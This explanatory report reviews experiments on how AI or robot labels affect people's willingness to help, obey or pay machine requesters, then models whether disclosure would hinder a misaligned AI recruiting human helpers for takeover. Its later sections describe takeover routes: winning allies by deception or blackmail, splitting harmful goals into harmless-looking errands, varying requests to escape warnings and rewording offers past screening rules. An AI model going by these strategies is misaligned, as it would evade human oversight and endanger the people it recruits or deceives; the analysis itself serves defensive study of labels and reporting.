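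The remaining gap hardly changed over the next eleven months, and after a year, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid about 1 percent less of the original late payment. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI damaged borrowers' attitude to the lender, because less effective human calls had no such lasting effect. When the first call came at a weekend or from a junior caller, repayment also started lower but caught up within days. But those calls were still much more effective than the AI's, so Choi and colleagues can't rule out that an equally ineffective human would have done the same harm.

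Most borrowers probably realised that an AI was calling. The sample greeting asks for the borrower by name and doesn't mention AI, but the synthetic voice was "easily recognized as not human". The lender never randomised whether borrowers were told, so the performance gap combines the AI's weaknesses as a caller with any dislike of AI, in unknown proportions.

The study had considerable weaknesses. Human callers rang each borrower 29 percent more often on the first day of contact, and for part of the period they were more likely to call a borrower's relatives or colleagues, which put extra pressure on the borrower. To account for the difference in the number of calls, Choi and colleagues looked only at the first call each borrower answered. After adjusting for the time of day, they found that conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter and that the share of borrowers who repaid the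 same day was 18 percentage points lower.

Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human, which suggests that recognising a machine was not enough to make them refuse. But borrowers had reasons to listen that a sales prospect lacks, because the caller could tell them about late fees and damage to their credit record. A stranger who gets an unexpected job offer can ignore it as freely as a sales prospect can ignore a pitch.

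Choi and colleagues also imagine a department chair who sends an AI to ask a colleague to join a tiresome committee. The colleague might refuse and then be less willing to help when the chair asks in person. An agent that names its customer, as the European Commission's guidelines expect, could expose that customer to the same reaction. A misaligned agent acting for nobody would have no customer whose reputation could suffer.

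### Promises to a machine

AI and human callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Of the borrowers who answered a first call from the AI, 44 percent made a promise, about 21 percentage points fewer than with a human. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise to the AI, and were 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the same day than those who had promised a human.

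This comparison is less reliable than the ones between randomly assigned groups, because borrowers chose whether to promise. The AI also counted promises to pay that day, while human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. That difference should have made borrowers who promised the AI quicker to pay, but they were slower.

Choi and colleagues also found that people who promised a human caller they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than people who didn't promise. With the AI caller, the difference was 13 points. A promise to the AI seems to have added less, though neither figure measures the effect of the promise alone, because people who promise are probably readier to pay in the first place.

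A research assistant read 100 transcripts of calls that the AI had recorded as promises and found a promise in only 84. These errors explain little of the 20-point gap. If the other 16 borrowers paid as rarely as people who made no promise, and a real promise to the AI was associated with the same 25-point difference in repayment as a promise to a human, removing those 16 would raise the AI's repayment figure by 0.16 × 25 = 4 points.

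Earlier experiments found that people dislike breaking promises. Choi and colleagues suggest a moral explanation, that people may feel they owe a machine no duty, or feel less shame when a machine witnesses them doing wrong. This fits the guilt reports in Karpus and colleagues' games. Another possible explanation is practical, since human callers generally followed up sooner after a promise, so borrowers had more reason to expect another call from them.

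If people broke their promises to an AI, the acceptance rate would overstate the help it gets. Some people would agree to fetch a parcel, for example, and never go. This is less of a risk for an agent that pays only on delivery than for one that asks for a favour.

A donation experiment found the reverse. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask people for money and then let them enter their actual donation in private. The odds that this amount differed from what they had offered in the chat were about twice as high if they thought they had been talking to a human (coefficient 0.70, e^0.70 ≈ 2.0). Shi and colleagues suggest that people make generous offers to other humans to save face.

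The two findings may be compatible. In both settings, people may promise more readily to a human because refusing a person is awkward. The donors could then break their promise without anyone confronting them, but a borrower who broke a promise to a human caller could expect another call.

### Donations to a labelled bot

Shi and colleagues recruited 790 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each of them $2. A chatbot asked them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. The bot was named "Jessie" for half the participants and "Jessie (bot)" for the other half. The name appeared beside every message, so participants saw it at least ten times.

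The label had almost no effect on whether people believed their partner was human. In the group that saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1 percent still said afterwards that their partner was human, compared with 34.3 percent in the group that saw plain "Jessie". One participant who saw the label explained that the replies were "heartfelt". Most people in the unlabelled group recognised Jessie as a bot from its rigid agenda and sometimes incoherent replies.

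The label alone had no clear effect on giving. Across all versions of the chat, 45 percent of participants donated. Whether people thought their partner was human did predict donations, regardless of the label. People who saw "Jessie" and believed she was human were the most likely to give, while those who saw "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely. An AI that poses as a person may therefore do worse than an honest one if the helper realizes it is an AI.

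When Shi and colleagues kept only the participants who believed the name they saw, the bot label did reduce giving. The coefficient was −0.52, which multiplies the odds of giving by about 0.59. If half of those who believed Jessie was human gave, about 37 percent of those who accepted the bot label would give. But dropping the doubters undoes the random assignment, which weakens this estimate. It compares the third of the unlabelled group who believed they were chatting with a human with the two-thirds of the labelled group who believed they were chatting with a bot. People who find the chat convincingly human may be more generous anyway.

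Asking participants a personal question, whether they had children, also encouraged donations from those who thought a person was asking but had no effect on those who recognised the bot. Shi and colleagues regard this resistance as a useful protection against abusive persuasion, which makes it troubling that a third of people missed or disbelieved the label.

Among participants who knew they were talking to a bot, those who thought it more competent were more likely to give. If that relationship is causal, the poor opinion of bots that Luo and colleagues measured in 2019 should matter less as models get better at conversation.

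### Donations to a modern AI

By 2026 a language model could raise more money than professional fundraisers in a text chat. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 fundraisers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or, in a control group, with an AI about a neutral topic.

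Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 percent. Much of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything, which is closer to an acceptance rate, was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell donors whether their partner was human or AI, or ask which they thought it was. The AI performed better, but the experiment didn't test whether labelling it as an AI would have changed that. Some donors may have guessed anyway. In the earlier experiments in the series, which tried to change political attitudes, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

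The AI's total effect was 21.3 points, 14.7 more than the fundraisers', so a label would have to remove about 69 percent of that effect to bring the AI down to their level. A drop as large as the one in Luo and colleagues' sales calls would be enough. The six-to-thirteen-point penalties in most of the games probably wouldn't be, though they measure something different and the comparison is rough.

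An AI that poses as a person may have to give up much of its advantage, because it can't send 300 words in a second and still pass as an ordinary stranger. In one of the attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that wrote at human length and speed. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but its lead over coached debaters disappeared. The fast version seems to have persuaded people by giving them more information (about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 from the slow one). The donation experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so this trade-off may be weaker when the request is for money.

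The same lead may not appear outside a survey, because the participants had signed up to talk to someone, the money was a small windfall, and the fundraisers had to type without pasting in prepared text. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the fundraisers on donations. This matters more for an AI that needs someone's continued support than for one that needs help with a single errand.

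### Changing a mind and paying a cost

Labels seem to have much less effect when people are only being asked to agree with an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the same text to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody.

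The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so this experiment avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues had. The AI label still made no significant difference. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label (95 percent interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was close to zero.

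Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled message the better baseline for judging a disclosure law, since human-written text normally has no label. The interval for that comparison includes a loss of up to 1.7 points, or about a sixth of the average effect. Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. A small penalty is therefore possible, but it would be far smaller than the one for sales calls. Labelling Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot likewise did not make it less persuasive.

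Other experiments do find that people rate AI arguments lower. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. People's opinions of a message don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds, so Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy before and after people read the message.

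People have more reason to care who is on the other side when they are asked to do something than when they are asked to agree with a message. A reader can check an argument for a policy without trusting its writer, and gives up nothing by reporting a new opinion in a survey. But a borrower has to trust the lender to keep to the loan's terms, a donor gives up money, and a helper gives up time and may risk not being paid. People may also say yes partly because they would feel bad about refusing a person, and an AI label can remove that motive without weakening any argument.

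Even without a label, an AI can change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on the two were uncorrelated. Conversations full of information changed attitudes the most but were less effective at getting people to take political action. The null result in Gallegos and colleagues therefore doesn't show that a labelled AI could recruit helpers as easily as an unlabelled one.

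What the label describes also matters. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing that ChatGPT had helped write an advertisement improved consumers' response, but a business was still making the offer. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the labels likewise identified who wrote the policy messages, and nobody was asking the reader for anything. A label on an AI agent, like the one on the sales bot, identifies whom the helper would be dealing with.

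An AI might combine both kinds of influence by first convincing someone that a cause is worthwhile, which a label would hardly hinder, and only later asking for an errand that serves the cause. By then the person might want to help whoever was asking. But the delay would weaken this approach. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

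The table compares the five main studies. None of them offered people money for a task, which changes the helper's incentives.

| Study and request | Year of the system | Was the label randomised? | Effect | What it suggests about helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: renew a loan, by phone | 2019 or earlier | Yes | Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7% | An early label can deter most people who would have agreed, at least when a scripted bot is asking |
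| Choi and colleagues: repay an overdue debt, by phone | 2021–2022 | No, but the voice was recognisably synthetic | AI callers recovered 12 points less by day five, and about 1% less after a year even though humans had taken over | People who agree to help an AI may be less likely to follow through |
| Shi and colleagues: give part of $2 in pay, by text | 2020 or earlier | Yes | No clear effect overall, but less giving among people who believed the label | A label does little if helpers don't believe it |
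| Hackenburg and colleagues: give part of a £1 bonus, by text | 2026 | No, and nobody told donors who was asking | Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus and fundraisers by 6.6% | A capable AI could lose two-thirds of its effect to a label and still match a professional |
| Gallegos and colleagues: support a policy, after reading a message | 2024 | Yes | No significant effect | Very little about errands, because agreeing cost nothing |

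## Do people do tasks for robots and AI employers they know to be machines?

Many people do tasks for machines, though they usually do less than they would for a person. In one series of experiments, about half of the participants kept working at a tedious job because a robot told them to. Students also held a locked door open for a robot carrying cookies. The evidence on paid jobs is weaker. Within about two weeks of its launch, RentAHuman, the site where AI agents can hire people, received tens of thousands of applications, but the site described nearly every requester as human.

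Nobody mistakes a knee-high robot on wheels for a person, even without a label. Anyone who helps it knows they are helping a machine, though they may still wonder whether a person is controlling it.

### Robots that tell people to keep working

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested whether a robot could get people to keep doing a job they wanted to stop. Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. Beforehand, they were told three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter urged them on with up to four increasingly firm statements, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue." The design follows Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give what they believed were electric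 shocks.

For half the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. 86 percent of participants continued to the end with the human and 46 percent with the robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), an article by two of the researchers. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some suspected it was broken but carried on anyway.

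The robot and the human experimenter differed in much more than their label, so the 40-point gap isn't a disclosure penalty. The robot was tiny, sounded like a child, and had a hidden person controlling it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers say they deliberately made its replies less varied than the human experimenter's.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, came closer to isolating the effect of what people believe about the requester. Their series of these experiments included a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own. They could have missed a real effect, but the second comparison is informative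 because a machine gave the orders either way, and the main difference was whether people thought a human was controlling it.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes two experiments with robots that followed a program, without a hidden operator. The human coach was also better matched to the robots, using the same scripted statements and ignoring any question the script didn't cover. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they asked to move on, their coach told them to keep practising. The table shows the average time between their first request to move on and their fifth, when the session ended.

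| Coach | Civilians at a university | US Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a robot about six feet tall | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |

People practised for the robots 28 to 45 percent as long as they did for the human. They were just as accurate for the robots, so those who continued were still making an effort. Although the cadets had learned to follow orders, they practised for the robots about as long as the civilians did.

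Only two of the 40 civilians with a robot coach refused outright, doing no further practice. An acceptance rate based on the first request would have been 95 percent, but it would not show how much sooner people gave up on a robot. Giving up early matters less when an AI needs a parcel collected than when it needs a month of work.

The shorter practice times may also partly reflect how useful participants found the coach. Several complained that the feedback hadn't helped them learn the task. Although the scripts were identical, the researchers suspect that this hurt the robots more than the human, since people tend to be less tolerant of imperfect machines.

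### Robots that ask for a favour

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested a robot that made requests as a stranger rather than as an experimenter. They put the small wheeled robot by the doors of two Harvard student residences, where it asked people to let it in. Entry required a card, and signs warned residents not to let others in behind them. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery.

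| What the robot asked for | People who were alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 helped (40%) | 1 of 1 helped |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 helped (19%) | 10 of 14 helped (71%) |
| To be let in with cookies | 16 of 21 helped (76%) | 8 of 10 helped (80%) |

Cookies quadrupled the acceptance rate among people who were alone, even though the robot was just as obviously a machine. Almost everyone who met the cookie robot thought it was delivering cookies, though the delivery was made up. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. An apparent purpose evidently mattered a great deal to these students.

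Groups mostly let the plain robot in too, perhaps because being with others reassured them. People usually read job offers alone, so the figures for individuals are a better guide to whether someone would accept an errand.

Booth and colleagues didn't test a human requester, but they cite a US aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airport security was looser then, in 1999, so the gap between the agents' success rate and the robot's means little. Still, the report is a reminder that people often let human strangers through doors too.

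In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and they helped it in 13 of those. Some may have thought of the danger only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns. But at least some people seem to have recognised a serious risk and still opened the door, perhaps assuming that someone else would deal with it. This suggests that labelling a requester as a machine is a weak safeguard.

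People's answers about whether the robot was acting on its own didn't significantly predict who helped, which agrees with Geiskkovitch and colleagues' result. Helping did correlate with general trust in autonomous systems (0.38). A label might therefore put off people who already distrust machines and have little effect on the rest.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested a longer favour in *A Matter of Height*. They told each of 44 students that a study was over and left the room to fetch confirmation of the student's course credit. A robotic table then rolled in, carrying a tablet with a request to answer 300 questions voluntarily. Thirty-two of the 44 students (73 percent) picked up the tablet. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions when the table was 95 cm tall and 80.6 when it was 132 cm tall. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), so height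 may matter less than the averages suggest.

Some students said they were curious, and others just wanted to help. But they knew they were in a robotics laboratory, where the researchers had an obvious use for a completed questionnaire, so many may have thought they were doing the researchers a favour. No human made the same request for comparison. As in the radar experiment, a high proportion of people agreed at first, but they did much less work than the requester wanted.

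### Advice and orders to do wrong

Helping an AI gain power might require lying or hurting someone. People could be more careful at that point if they knew an AI was involved, but the available experiments provide little evidence for this.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people written advice before a task in which they could earn more by misreporting a die roll. Some of the advice encouraged honesty and some encouraged lying. An AI had written some of each kind and people had written the rest, and the researchers told only some participants the source. Advice to lie made people lie more, whether an AI or a person had written it, and telling participants the source made no difference to their behaviour. Advice to be honest didn't make people more honest.

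This resembles Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labels didn't weaken policy messages. But participants made extra money by following the advice to lie, and may have welcomed an excuse. A helper who breaks a rule for an AI does it for the AI's benefit and may be the one who gets caught, so whether the request comes from an AI could matter more.

Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Doliński and Konrad Maj of SWPS University in Poland tested whether people would obey a robot's orders to hurt someone. They repeated part of Milgram's experiment, with a robot commanding one group and a professor commanding another. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* explains that participants had to press ten buttons in turn, each supposedly giving a stronger electric shock to a learner who made mistakes. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In each group, 18 of 20 people pressed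 all ten buttons.

These equal rates don't establish that people obey robots and professors equally. With 20 people per group, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 19 percentage points in either direction. High obedience to both also leaves little room for a difference to show.

The result still contrasts with the 40-point gap in the file-renaming experiment. One reason may be that pressing ten buttons takes much less time than 80 minutes of renaming files, so participants had far fewer chances to lose patience with the robot. They may also have been obeying the university rather than the robot. Cormier and colleagues, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, observed that participants may transfer the robot's authority to a person. In a laboratory there is always a researcher who set up the task and presumably wouldn't let anyone come to harm. An AI agent that writes to strangers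 has no such institution behind it, although it could claim to have one.

None of these experiments had an AI employer tell a paid worker to break a rule. Such a worker would be under more pressure than someone who only reads advice, because refusing could cost them income. They might also worry more about taking the blame, since nobody can prosecute the AI that gave the order.

### Paid work on RentAHuman

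Some of the only field evidence on paid work for AI agents comes from the 303 RentAHuman job offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, about a third of them posted through channels built for software. The study's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953, so one of the figures must be wrong. Neither total is a good guide to how many applications a typical offer received, because a single offer received 7,815.

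Far fewer people were formally hired. One offer can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 offers had 12,049 places between them. Requesters had filled 295 of these, or about 2.4 percent:

295 / 12,049 ≈ 2.4 percent

The study's text instead gives 97.4 percent, which is 295 filled places divided by 303 offers. A table in the study gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent, possibly because it leaves out nine partly filled offers that accounted for 194 of the filled places. The remaining 101 places would give 0.8 percent.

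Neither percentage measures how many workers refused. Applications outnumbered filled places by at least 100 to one, so there were plenty of applicants but too few requesters who completed a hire. Some applicants, though, might have dropped out after seeing the details or never turned up.

Some workers may also have done jobs that the site never counted. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no filled places on record. Requesters may have got what they wanted from people who did the task while applying, though some could have closed an offer without hiring anyone.

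It is also unclear how many applicants thought they were applying to an AI. The site labelled nearly every poster "human", but some posters used display names such as "Claude", "Cursor Agent" and "OmegaAI Bot". Applicants could have believed the label, guessed from the name that the poster was an AI, or not cared.

Offers posted through software drew 48 applications per 1,000 views, about 13 percent fewer than the 55 for offers posted through the website. Mehta and Deshkumar think the software-posted offers may have had less appealing descriptions. Even if suspicion of AI explained the whole difference, the effect would be much smaller than the 80 percent fall found in Luo and colleagues' sales calls. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of that suspicion, because the jobs differed and the channel doesn't show whether the poster is a person or an AI.

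One offer came close to presenting its requester as an AI. An account named "Bubo Dangerson", connected through software, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, and its first-person description included the sentence "I need a body." The offer drew 31 applications, about the same as the median offer, although it paid more than three times the median. Applicants might have taken it for a joke, and a person could have written it. Nobody knows how many would have applied if an ordinary design client had posted the same job.

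Some of the other offers sought help with fraud, impersonation and similar abuses, and these attracted applicants too.

The site could measure the disclosure penalty directly by showing an accurate AI label to a random half of the workers who view a job. The experiment would also test the prediction by Luna, the AI shop manager, that disclosure deters applicants. But it would probably underestimate the penalty among the general public, because people who register on a site where AI agents hire humans presumably object to AI employers less than most people do.

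### When a label is likely to matter more

As the economic games suggested, pay should make an AI label less of a deterrent. The people who helped the robots at Harvard and answered the table's questions earned nothing extra for it, and money might have persuaded more people to help. But pay only helps if people expect to receive it. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the job is finished, yet the researcher who followed the Instagram page still got nothing. A worker who doubts that an AI will pay, or who wonders whom to sue if it doesn't, might refuse because of the label. None of these studies varied both the pay and the label, so the size of either effect is unknown.

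Novelty could have raised some of the acceptance rates. Many of the Harvard students stopped to photograph the robot, and one said she let it in only to share a video on Snapchat. More than half of the RentAHuman offers came in the site's first five days, when curiosity about it was probably high. If people help machines partly for the experience, they should become less willing as it becomes ordinary, and a label would then deter more of them.

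Familiarity could also reduce the disclosure penalty, as it seemed to among Luo and colleagues' customers. People who receive work from AI agents every week may stop noticing the label. Booth and colleagues think trust in robots may be fragile, since students who had heard about a robot breaking into a building would probably have been less trusting. One widely reported crime might therefore make a disclosure penalty measured this year out of date.

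Authority helps a machine only in some circumstances. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that people obey a robot more when they see it as having authority. But Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes a study in which robots were more persuasive when researchers presented them as peers than as authority figures. The findings may be compatible if people accept a machine's authority when it comes from an institution but resent it when the machine claims it for itself. An AI agent that names a real company as its customer, as the European Commission's guidelines expect, would gain some authority from the disclosure and would probably get more help than one that wrote to strangers as their new boss.

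People also seem to judge a machine's request by the harm it could do. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a home robot asked for strange favours, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. People were less willing to do things they couldn't undo, and nobody did anything that breached digital privacy. A bot label may therefore matter most when a request already looks odd, because it gives the helper one more reason to be suspicious.

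Many useful jobs don't look odd. One job offered on RentAHuman was to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a task like this appears harmless whatever the answers are for. An AI with a harmful goal could divide the work into jobs of this kind. A worker who saw only one of them would have little reason to refuse, even if the job was accurately labeled as coming from an AI.

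## Would a lower acceptance rate leave an AI without the help it needs?

A lower acceptance rate probably wouldn't leave an AI without help if many people could do the job. An AI that loses four-fifths of its acceptances can make up for them by asking about five times as many people, and sending messages takes almost no effort. The loss matters much more when the AI needs particular people, or when each extra request gives someone another chance to report it.

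### Why an AI would need people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs of roughly human ability could be dangerous enough to defeat humanity. Many arguments about AI takeover instead imagine a system so much cleverer than people that it could hack almost any computer or invent its own weapons. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs might turn on humanity and considers what would happen if they coordinated to do it.

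His argument starts with numbers. Suppose that training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

This is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that any organisation could quickly find useful work for so many copies, but accepts that a takeover would be plausible with fewer.

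Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for human allies. They might win these allies over by deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. Allies could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, and the authorities would have trouble noticing a threat on property that officially belonged to people. Even a single AI might hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit "a few human allies" and earn money until those allies were running a huge number of AIs.

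An AI with human helpers needs less ability of its own, because people already have hands, bank accounts and a legal identity. But Karnofsky doesn't treat human help as indispensable. AIs might hide their work on a company's own servers, or rent computing power while posing as an ordinary customer, so a refusal might rule out only one of several options.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on AIs having many easy routes to takeover. An AI with fewer and harder routes has to weigh whether an attempt is worth the risk. Labels are more likely to matter for an AI in that position than for one that can choose another route.

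Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND is more sceptical that an AI would get the help it needed. Writing in Scientific American, he lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

- the goal of doing so
- control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

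Vermeer's team concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail if any of the four requirements were missing. Takeover is an easier aim than extinction, and an AI that ruled people could keep using their labour, so the last requirement might not apply to a takeover. The third, getting human help while keeping the plan secret, still would. Those two needs conflict because an AI has to reveal something to everyone it asks for help.

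The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, disagreed in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that once people had lost control, an AI could get a tiny part of the population to make weapons, perhaps by giving them a false reason, and would not need to hurry. But until people lose control, an AI has to find helpers among people who can still refuse or call the police.

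### When one willing person is enough

If each person accepts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N people accepts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses an invented figure of 10 percent for the share of people who would accept an unlabelled request. Applying the 79.7 percent fall from the 2019 sales calls leaves 2.03 percent. The fall was much smaller in most of the other experiments, so the example is more likely to overstate than understate how much labels deter people.

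| People asked | Chance of at least one helper, unlabelled (p = 10%) | Chance of at least one helper, labelled (p = 2.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 64% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 257 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

With the label, the AI has to ask 257 people to have the same chance of getting help as it would by asking 50 without the label. It pays only those who accept, so it doesn't have to pay five times as much. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a RentAHuman offer of $12 each to 100 workers costs at most $1,200, however many others read the offer and ignore it.

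An AI can also easily reach many candidates. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, and more than nine in ten of the offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected allowed remote work. Even if only one in 1,000 registered workers were willing to do a job, the site would have more than 500 candidates.

A takeover would require more than one errand, and small chances of failure on each add up. Suppose it needs 100 errands, each with its own pool of candidates. If the AI asks 200 people about each errand and labels every request, the chance that all 100 find a helper is only about 19 percent. Asking 500 people about each raises it to 99.6 percent. The AI can overcome the label by asking more people, but that means sending 50,000 requests, and some recipients may tell someone.

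### When the AI needs particular people

A lower acceptance rate matters more when an AI needs particular people and can't ask anyone else. If a plan requires three such people, each independently 50 percent likely to agree, the chance that all three do is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If an AI label lowers each person's chance by one-fifth, to 40 percent, the chance that all three agree falls by nearly half, to 6.4 percent.

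The damage shrinks quickly as substitutes are added for each role. The next table keeps the three roles but varies how many people could fill each one. The last column applies the drop from the sales calls. All the starting figures are again invented.

| Candidates for each role | Each accepts with 50% probability | Each accepts with 40% probability | Each accepts with about 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
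| 1 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 67% | 48% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 98% | 28% |

Some jobs have few candidates, even on a site with hundreds of thousands of workers. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account called "Clawdia", connected through software, that offered a job delivering a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Only workers who were nearby and free at that hour could have done it, so a few refusals might have been enough to stop the delivery.

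The hardest people to replace are those with access that nobody else has, such as the company heads and political leaders whom Karnofsky imagines AIs threatening. Labeling the requester as an AI may make little difference to them. People in such jobs usually check who is contacting them, and someone who gives in to blackmail does so because of the threat, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Labels probably matter most for people who are somewhat easier to replace: specialists with scarce skills who take on outside work and don't investigate every client.

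### When people refuse together

The formula assumes that people answer independently of one another, but not that they are all equally willing. If one person in ten always accepts and the rest never do, asking 50 people at random from a large population still gives a 99.5 percent chance of finding a helper. The formula fails when something makes many people refuse at once, such as a news story about a crime or a site that blocks the offer.

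Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a warning has already spread and nobody will accept. Otherwise, each person has a 50 percent chance of accepting. The average acceptance rate is still 10 percent, but the chance of finding a helper among 50 people is now 20 percent, and asking 5,000 people wouldn't raise it. An experiment that measured only the average wouldn't reveal this.

An AI could respond by changing the request. If it tried ten unrelated approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of escaping the warnings, at least one would escape them about 89 percent of the time. People would need warnings that covered the general pattern, which are harder to write without also discouraging honest work.

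Sites can create this kind of shared obstacle themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen job offers for signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to WhatsApp. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers, and only one of those was harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after sorting the same 303 offers by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The other 51 flagged offers are also hard to interpret, because the six kinds of abuse in the study account for at most 35 offers. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that requesters could evade the rules by rewording their offers or splitting up large ones. The rules also wouldn't flag a plain parcel job.

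A single government decision could also replace thousands of individual acceptances. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* suggests that rival governments racing to build powerful AI might knowingly give it a secure base and their cooperation, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone. A disclosure label would make no difference in that case, because the staff of a military research site would already know they were working with an AI.

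An AI could also raise its fee. Doubling the median RentAHuman offer would add only $25 per helper, although nobody has measured how much extra pay would offset any deterrent effect of an AI label. A very high fee for a simple errand might make people more suspicious and more likely to report it.

### When people report the request

So far a refusal has cost the AI nothing except another message. Now let q be the chance that a person who receives a request reports it. Assume that the AI asks people one at a time, that nobody both accepts and reports, and that the first report stops the AI. If it never runs out of people to ask, the chance that it finds a helper before someone reports it is

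p / (p + q)

The number of people asked drops out of the formula because asking more people speeds up acceptances and reports by the same factor. If the AI needs three helpers before the first report, its chance is the cube of its chance of getting one. The reporting rates below are invented.

| Situation | Accept | Report | One helper before a report | Three helpers before a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
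| No label | 10% | 2% | 83% | 58% |
| The label only deters people from accepting | 2.03% | 2% | 50% | 13% |
| The label also prompts reports | 2.03% | 5% | 29% | 2% |

In this model, doubling the reporting rate helps as much as halving the acceptance rate. Doubling reports may be much easier if they are rare. Raising them from two per 100 requests to four requires two more people to report, while halving a 10 percent acceptance rate requires five more people to refuse. If nobody reports, refusals alone never stop an AI that has enough people to ask. Detection could therefore matter more than refusal, and refusals would help mainly by forcing the AI to ask more people, any of whom might report it.

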